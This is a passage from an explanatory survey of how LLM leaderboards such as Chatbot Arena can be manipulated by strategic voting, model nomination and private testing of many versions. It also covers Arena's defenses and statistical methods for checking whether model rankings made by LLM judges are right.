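The 45-place rise that the abstract attributes to combining the attacks came from an experiment that combined only nomination and prompting. That rise was an extreme case, since only nine models in the experiment rose by more than ten places. Strategic voting was more dependable: with recalculated ratings, every model below second place could rise by at least one place, and 23 rose by more than ten. The simple rule was better at lifting models near the top, and put 15 different models into the top five, each in a separate simulation.

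Nomination usually moved a model by one to seven places, but one model rose from 19th to fourth. Prompting could have an effect with as few as 500 added votes. Fleisig and colleagues mostly grouped prompts by language, but grouping them by traits such as creativity or mathematics also moved models by up to 14 places. An arena that checked only for unusual languages would therefore miss much of the problem.

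A model was easiest to move up the ranking by voting or nomination if several others had slightly higher ratings, as in Hays and colleagues' simulations. Some of this movement may happen without intent to manipulate. When Fleisig and colleagues removed one family of models from the data, the remaining models moved by up to four ranks relative to one another. Removing the same number of votes at random accounted for only part of these changes.

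These are upper limits for the most favorable cases. The experiments used past votes, and the main results for strategic voting assume that the voter knows which models wrote the responses. The added models had exactly the same results as existing ones, whereas a real copy would collect its own votes. A clone-invariant rating should resist this idealized form of nomination better than Bradley–Terry does.

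To limit nomination, Fleisig and colleagues tried giving more weight to wins by strong models. They replaced Borda count's equal steps with harmonic weights of 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. A blend with a 75% share of harmonic weights cut the largest rise from 15 places to 8, but the average of the models' largest possible rises went from 2.74 places to 2.81. Using only harmonic weights increased this average to 4.39 places. The blend also changed the ranking before anyone manipulated it. Its Kendall correlation with the ordinary ranking was 0.946, which corresponds to about 40 reversed pairs among 1,485.

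They suggest countering skewed prompts by grouping similar ones and giving each group equal weight. As with equilibrium ratings, the arena's operators would have to decide whether frequent requests should count more.

### Larger boards and Arena's defenses

The more votes a leaderboard has, the more an attacker needs to change its ranking. When Fleisig and colleagues varied the size of their dataset from a quarter to twice the original, manipulating the same share of votes produced about the same rise. In the original data, many models could gain two or three places with fewer than 2,000 strategic votes, or 2% of the total. On Arena's text leaderboard, which has more than 5 million votes, 2% would be 100,000. This is only a rough estimate, because that leaderboard has far more votes than any dataset they tested and includes more models.

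Two earlier studies used about 1.7 million past votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), written in collaboration with Arena's developers, simulated an attacker who votes only when the target model appears. Moving a model from fifth place to first took 3,127 votes, but the attacker needed 206,000 interactions with the site to cast them because the target appeared rarely. Low-ranked models, which usually have fewer votes, were easier to move. One rose from 129th to 125th with 381 votes.

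Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, showed that voting on every pair is much more efficient, for the reason the Borda example illustrates. In one simulation, a small model rose 15 places, while about 27,000 ordinary votes moved it by only one. Some improvements took only hundreds of votes, and close races need even fewer. Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that removing 0.003% of Arena's votes, or three in 100,000, can change which model ranks first.

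Both vote-rigging teams warned Arena in the summer or fall of 2024. The site already had bot protection, limits on how often a user could vote and checks for malicious users, and it discarded votes on responses that revealed a model's name. By January 2025, it was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs. These measures work mainly by making an attack more expensive, since the attacker has to spread the votes over many accounts.

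Checks on voting patterns quickly catch a user who always favors one model and votes randomly on the rest, but they miss one who follows the public ranking on the other pairs. The study with Arena's developers found that adding random errors to the published ratings would expose such users but would make the public ranking less accurate. Fleisig and colleagues also recommend preventing users from viewing many comparisons without voting, which makes it harder to wait for a useful pair. None of these checks would stop a large group of real people from each casting a few strategic votes.

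In January 2025, Arena wasn't aware of any attempts to manipulate its ranking. None of these studies tried the attacks on the live site, so they show that the rating method is vulnerable but not that anyone has exploited it.

### Testing many versions in private

A developer can get several chances at a high score without publishing multiple copies of a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported in April 2025 that Arena let some developers test several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous names and publish only the best result. It counted 27 such versions from Meta, before the release of Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a smaller developer whose models compete on the site.

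The researchers tested the effect by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. A simulation suggested bigger gains, but the paper describes it inconsistently. In one place, testing ten versions adds about 100 points, and in another, testing 20 adds about 50.

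LMArena, which operates the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depended entirely on how much the researchers had assumed the versions would differ. In LMArena's own simulation, picking the best of 50 identical versions after 3,000 votes gained about 11 points, and the advantage faded as new votes came in. LMArena also pointed out that the identical copies had overlapping error ranges, and that any developer could test several versions if the site had room.

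A rough calculation supports the operator's figure. Against equal opponents, a rating based on n votes has a standard error of about 347/√n Elo points, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The highest rating among 50 identical versions will be about 2.25 standard errors too high on average, or 14 points, and slightly less if some votes are ties. The 17-point gap between the identical copies isn't surprising either. Given their error ranges, luck would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time.

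A gain of 11 points is small, but it could move a model up several places, because only 26 points separated first and tenth place in Arena's November table. The gain is larger when each version gets fewer votes. Picking the best of 27 identical versions after 1,000 votes each would add about 22 points.

*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena's side on the simulation, points out that if the versions really differ in quality, private testing helps the developer find the best one, which is part of a benchmark's job. The developer misleads the public only if the winning score is partly luck or if the model it releases differs from the one ranked. The second problem happened with Llama 4. Willison (2025) quotes the site's statement that Meta should have made clear that the ranked model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

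After the dispute, in May 2025, LMArena adopted a new rule. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, the released model's score would be labeled "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes after release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the current policy, applies a similar label to every model tested anonymously before release. It also requires models with early public access on the site to be identical to the versions later released. Developers may still test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw a version they don't want. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had recommended publishing every result and limiting each developer to, for example, three versions at a time.

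New votes reduce the selection bias more slowly if the old ones still count. Suppose luck leaves a version's rating 11 points too high after 3,000 votes. Another 3,000 votes would reduce the expected error to about 5.5 points if the site counted all 6,000, whereas a rating based only on the new votes would have no selection bias.

Private testing also gives developers data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the arena's comparison data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. In an experiment, raising the share of arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on the arena-hard prompts from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that a model judges the responses to these prompts, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. That is a fair objection to the exact figure,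 but the training brought little improvement on other tasks, which suggests that the model had adapted to this kind of test rather than become better overall.

### What a shared leaderboard does to the models

Most developers probably respond to a leaderboard mainly by improving what it rewards. If they all train for the same votes, their models might become alike. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, study this as a game between N developers, each of which divides its investment among several skills. Developer i's payoff is its average win rate minus its costs:

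$$u_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\sum_k w_k\,\sigma(\theta_{ik} - \theta_{jk}) - \text{cost}_i$$

Here θ(ik) is developer i's level in skill k, w(k) is the weight of that skill in the evaluation, and σ is a curve, such as Bradley–Terry's, that turns a difference in level into a probability of winning. Each developer also has a production function, which determines how much skill its investment produces.

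The central result is that the outcome depends on how similar the developers' production functions are. In one example, two developers compete in two equally weighted skills, say coding and poetry. One developer is four times as productive in coding, and the other in poetry. A developer that invests x in its strong skill reaches level ln(1 + x), and each unit of investment costs 1/18.

At one equilibrium, each developer invests one unit in its strong skill and nothing in the other. The first developer, whose strong skill is coding, then wins 2/3 of the coding comparisons and 1/3 of the poetry comparisons, for an overall win rate of 50%. Investing slightly more in coding would raise its win rate by 1/18 per unit, which equals the cost per unit. The same investment in poetry would raise it by only 1/36 per unit, so the developer invests nothing in poetry.

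If both developers were equally productive in both skills, there would be an equilibrium in which each invests 1.25 units in coding and 1.25 in poetry. Their models would have the same skills, and each would still win 50% of the time. But Raman and colleagues also construct a case in which developers with very different production functions end up with almost the same balance of skills.

They then compared these possibilities with Arena ratings from March 2024 to September 2026, using eight categories such as coding and creative writing. After removing differences in overall strength, they found little evidence that developers were converging on a common profile. Of 104 pairs of developer and category, 29 stayed on the same side of the average in every quarter. Cohere's models, for example, were consistently better at creative writing than their overall strength would predict. However, these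 specialties have shrunk after growing at first.

Developers also improved most where they were furthest behind. Among 12 developers with enough releases, trailing the best rival by 10 more points was associated with an extra 4.8 points of improvement in the next model. Some of this could be regression to the mean, since an unluckily low rating tends to rise at the next measurement, but the researchers' checks suggest noise doesn't explain all of it.

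Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't show that the leaderboard caused these patterns. Developers also learn from one another's published methods and compete for the same customers, which could help lagging developers catch up. The game leaves out copying, private testing and strategic votes, and it assumes that developers care about their win rate rather than their rank.

The most important finding for anyone trying to protect a ranking may be that the top models are now closer together. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leading model and the tenth shrank by 53%, and the gap between the leader and the 50th shrank by 66%. As a result, a lucky draw or a batch of strategic votes that once moved a model by one place can now move it by several.

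## Testing whether the ranking is right

An evaluator without reference answers can still check a ranking for particular faults, though a bad ranking can pass any one check. The practical checks are to repeat the round, remove some of the judges, hide questions with known answers among the rest, include a deliberately damaged model, and compare the ranking with people's judgments of the same responses.

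### Repeating the round

If a second round puts the same models in a very different order, neither order is very trustworthy. Rerunning only the judges measures how much their verdicts vary by chance. Having the models answer again also captures chance variation in their answers, and using new prompts captures how much the ranking depends on which prompts were chosen. A judge whose settings allow little randomness will give nearly the same verdicts on the same answers, so a similar ranking after rerunning only the judges is weak evidence that the ranking would hold on other prompts.

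Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, recommend measuring two kinds of consistency. The coefficient of consistency, ζ, needs only one round of pairwise verdicts. It depends on the number of cycles among triples of models, such as A over B, B over C and C over A:

$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \binom{s_i}{2}, \qquad \zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}}$$

Here s(i) is the number of rivals that model i beats. A triple without a cycle has one model that beats the other two, so the sum counts those triples, and T is the number of triples that remain. The largest possible number of cycles, T(max), is n(n² − 1)/24 for an odd number of models and n(n² − 4)/24 for an even number.

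Six stories make 20 triples, of which at most 8 can be cycles. Suppose a judge prefers one story to all the others, and the next three form a cycle but all beat the bottom two. The win counts are 5, 3, 3, 3, 1 and 0, the sum is 10 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 19, and T is 20 − 19 = 1, so ζ is 1 − 1/8, or 0.875. A judge who tossed a coin for each pair would produce five cycles on average, for a ζ of 0.375, so a middling value is weak evidence of consistency in a small pool. With a hundred models, coin tosses would give a ζ of about 0.03.

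Pokharel and colleagues measure agreement between runs with Kendall's coefficient, τ, computed on the rankings from two independent rounds. Either τ or ζ can be high while the other is low. A judge that picked a random order before each round and stuck to it would have a ζ of 1, but its rankings from different rounds would be unrelated. A judge that repeated the same cycles every round would have a low ζ and a τ of 1.

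τ also depends on the amount of data. In a simulation with 30 items, the estimate of ζ stayed near 0.86 however many pairs the researchers sampled, while τ rose from about 0.55 with a fifth of the pairs to 1 with all of them. (It had to reach 1, because both runs then contained the same verdicts.) An evaluator who finds a high ζ and a low τ should therefore collect more comparisons. If ζ is low, the order may depend on how the voting rule happens to resolve the contradictions.

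The researchers then had three small open models prioritize homeless households and emergency patients. Llama 3 8B had the highest ζ on all four datasets. Qwen2.5 7B had the highest τ on all four but the lowest ζ on three, so an evaluator using only one measure would have chosen a different judge depending on which measure it was.

They also found that the share of triples in a cycle stayed about the same as the number of cases grew, whereas in their idealized simulation it shrank. But they drew the smaller sets at random from the larger ones. A random triple from a random sample is also a random triple from the whole set, so the average share could hardly have changed. This also means that a modest random sample is enough to estimate the share.

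In a peer round, ζ is informative only if judges compare answers in pairs. A judge that ranks all the answers in one list can't produce a cycle, so its ζ is always 1. Calculating ζ for each judge is also better than calculating it for the panel's majority verdicts, which can cycle even when every judge is consistent.

A judge that always preferred the longer story would score perfectly on both measures, provided no two stories were equally long. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't detect a consistent bias.

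### How many judgments a ranking needs

An evaluator who wants a stable ranking also has to know when to stop collecting verdicts. Checking an ordinary significance test after every verdict and stopping at the first positive result makes false findings much more likely. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that allows such repeated checking.

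In the simplest form of the test, each of the two models has a running total that starts at 1. If the evaluator bets on a win rate of 64%, each verdict multiplies the winner's total by 2 × 0.64 = 1.28 and the loser's by 2 × 0.36 = 0.72. The comparison ends when either total reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of picking the worse model. For α = 5%, the threshold is 20.

If the better model's true win rate is μ, the evaluator bets on that rate, and the prompts are a random sample, the expected number of judgments is about

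$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\mu \ln(2\mu) + (1-\mu)\ln(2(1-\mu))}$$

plus a constant that doesn't depend on α. For a win rate of 64%, this gives 2.996/0.0397, or about 75.

| Better model's win rate | Elo gap | Judgments needed, before the constant |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 191 | 23 |
| 64% | 100 | 75 |
| 55% | 35 | 598 |
| 51% | 7 | about 15,000 |

The 26 points between first and tenth place in Arena's November table would require around a thousand judgments for that one pair.

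To rank a whole pool, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use this test inside a sorting algorithm, which skips pairs whose order already follows from other results. Sorting six models takes at most ten comparisons instead of fifteen. If each comparison has a 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one mistake could be as high as 50%. Lowering α to 0.5% per comparison reduces that to at most 5%, but a comparison in which the better model wins 64% of the time then needs about 133 judgments instead of 75. If neighboring models are 100 points apart, the full ranking needs at most about 1,330 judgments plus the constants, since models further apart need fewer.

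The procedure also favors prompts that are likely to separate the two models, and corrects for this so that the result still applies to the original mix of prompts. Suppose a model wins 90% of the time on one prompt and 60% on another, for an average of 75%. Even if these rates were known exactly, choosing prompts this way would lower the expected number of judgments only from about 23 to 21. The reduction is larger when prompts differ more. In the researchers' experiments, the whole method needed about 7 to 22% of the full evaluation budget.

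The guarantee for a comparison covers only the two models in it, which matters when preferences cycle. Suppose again that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 64% of the time. A sorting algorithm that compares A with B and then B with C will return A, B, C without comparing A with C. If it compares B with C and then C with A, it will return B, C, A. Every verdict is correct in both cases, but the winner depends on which pairs the algorithm compares first. An evaluator can detect the cycle by testing some of the skipped pairs.

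The guarantee also concerns what the judges prefer. With biased judges, more votes only make the biased ranking more certain.

### Removing judges

Recomputing the ranking without one judge shows whether the result depends on that judge. This requires no new verdicts. Removing any judge makes the results noisier, so the evaluator should compare the change with the changes from removing other judges.

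A ranking can do very well on this check when one model family controls the panel. If five of seven judges are versions of the same model and always agree, removing any one judge leaves at least four of them among the remaining six, so no majority verdict changes. Removing all five leaves two judges, whose verdicts may produce a completely different order. The evaluator should therefore remove related models from the panel together but keep their answers in the pool. If the answers were removed too, the evaluator wouldn't know whether the ranking changed because of the missing judges or the missing competitors.

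If removing a family of judges changes the ranking, the change doesn't show which version is right, since the removed family may have contained the best judges. A ranking that stays the same after every removal can still be wrong, because models from different companies also share errors. If all seven judges give longer stories higher scores, every possible panel will favor the same long-winded model.

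### Planting answers of known quality

The evaluator can include some questions that have reference answers, without marking them or showing the judges the answers, and then check whether the scheme gives the highest ratings to the models that were right most often. This tests the ranking's accuracy directly, but only on questions that have reference answers. The judges may rank models correctly on mathematics because they can solve the problems themselves or saw them in training, and neither helps them judge a short story.

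To test a ranking of models on story writing, an evaluator can damage one model's stories and enter them as an extra competitor, which should finish below the original. Deleting every other sentence is easy, but it also shortens the stories, so a judge that rewards length would pass the test for the wrong reason. A better test keeps the length the same and adds a contradiction that a reader would notice, such as a character opening a letter that he burned two pages earlier.

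A panel that notices a missing ending may still be unable to tell a good story from a competent one, and that distinction decides the top places. Testing several levels of damage, from severe to slight, would show roughly where the panel stops noticing. The evaluator should leave the damaged model out of the final calculation, because adding a weak competitor can change the order of the others.

### Comparing with people

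The most relevant comparison is with people's judgments of the same responses, which Gao and colleagues lacked when they compared their rankings with Chatbot Arena's. Even with those judgments, a high correlation can hide a failure to rank the leading models correctly. Suppose the panel orders a pool of 20 models correctly except for the top five, which it puts in random order. Those five make ten pairs, of which five will be reversed on average. With 190 pairs in total, Kendall's coefficient is (185 − 5)/190, or 0.947. Adding a few weak models to the pool would raise it further. Anyone choosing between the leading models needs to know the agreement within that group, which here is zero on average.

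### Bounding a judge's errors with a few labels

People can rarely judge every response, but a small sample of their verdicts can show how often a model judge is wrong. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses such a sample to estimate a model's failure rate, the share of its responses that people would reject. It describes the judge by its true-positive rate, the share of failures that it flags, and its false-positive rate, the share of acceptable responses that it flags.

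Suppose that people check 100 of a model's stories for plots that contradict themselves and find 20. The judge flags 16 of those 20 and 8 of the 80 sound stories. It also flags 520 of another 2,000 stories that nobody has checked, or 26%. The method then works as follows:

1. It sets limits on the judge's error rates from the 100 checked stories. Shen and colleagues use 75% credible intervals, ranges that should contain the true value with a probability of 75%. Here they are about 67 to 87% for the true-positive rate and 7 to 15% for the false-positive rate.
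2. It searches within these limits for the failure rate and error rates that together make all the counts most probable.

In this example, the estimated failure rate is about 21%, five points below the judge's own figure. The standard error is about 3.2 points, compared with 4 for the 100 human labels alone, so adding the 2,000 model verdicts reduces the error about as much as adding roughly 60 human labels would.

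The limits make no difference here, because the best fit without them already lies inside them. They help when labels are scarce and the unrestricted estimate tends toward implausible error rates. They also introduce some bias, because the intervals can be wrong. If each interval independently has a 75% chance of being right, both are right only about 56% of the time. Shen and colleagues accept this bias to reduce random variation, and report a mean squared error up to about 9% below that of comparable methods. An extended version, which estimates the judge's errors separately at different levels of confidence, had a mean squared error up to about 30% below that of the strongest alternative.

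The method estimates one model's failure rate and doesn't produce a ranking. To rank six models, an evaluator would need labels for each, since a judge may be more lenient toward some models than others. With the numbers in the example, the difference between two models would have a standard error of about 4.5 points, too large to separate failure rates of 21% and 25%. If the checked stories came from easier prompts than the rest, the estimate could also have narrow limits and still be wrong.

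### When experts are the standard

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well current models can judge work that even experts find hard to assess. For each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, a model has to pick the one that an experienced researcher preferred. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, did so 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing would score 50% on average, with a standard error of about 5 points, so even the best result was only narrowly better than chance. Baig and colleagues found that no other model clearly beat chance.

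To produce the human labels, four of the ten researchers scored each of 135 proposals from 1 to 5. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the proposals in response to 45 prompts. At first, a researcher's preferences matched those of others only 53% of the time, which is close to chance, so one expert's first impressions would have been a poor standard for comparing models. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The revised judgments that they held with strong confidence matched those of researchers outside the discussion 68% of the time. The benchmark keeps only these high-confidence judgments, and only where the two scores differed by at least two points.

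The 77% is also an estimate. For many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues combined scores from different people. On the 50 pairs that allowed a direct check, *TASTE* reports 83%. In the discussion below that announcement, one author agreed that a fairer comparison would be with "pairs of researchers, after a discussion stage", since the models had no chance to confer.

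Two of the models' weaknesses matter for peer evaluation. Swapping the order of the proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, despite instructions not to. Removing the prompt raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same prompt.

Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs from different prompts. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same settings, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs from the same prompt. Those 18 are the closest match to a peer round, where all responses answer the same prompt, but they are too few for a reliable figure.

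Low agreement with experts doesn't prove that a judge is wrong, because the experts' preferences may not predict which research would succeed. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scored models by experimental results instead. On eight AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and interpreted the results while a separate coding agent ran them. It used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Opus 5.5 is newer than the models in the August test, and designing experiments is a different skill from judging proposals. The model also received results after each experiment and could correct its mistakes, which a judge comparing two proposals or two short stories can't do.
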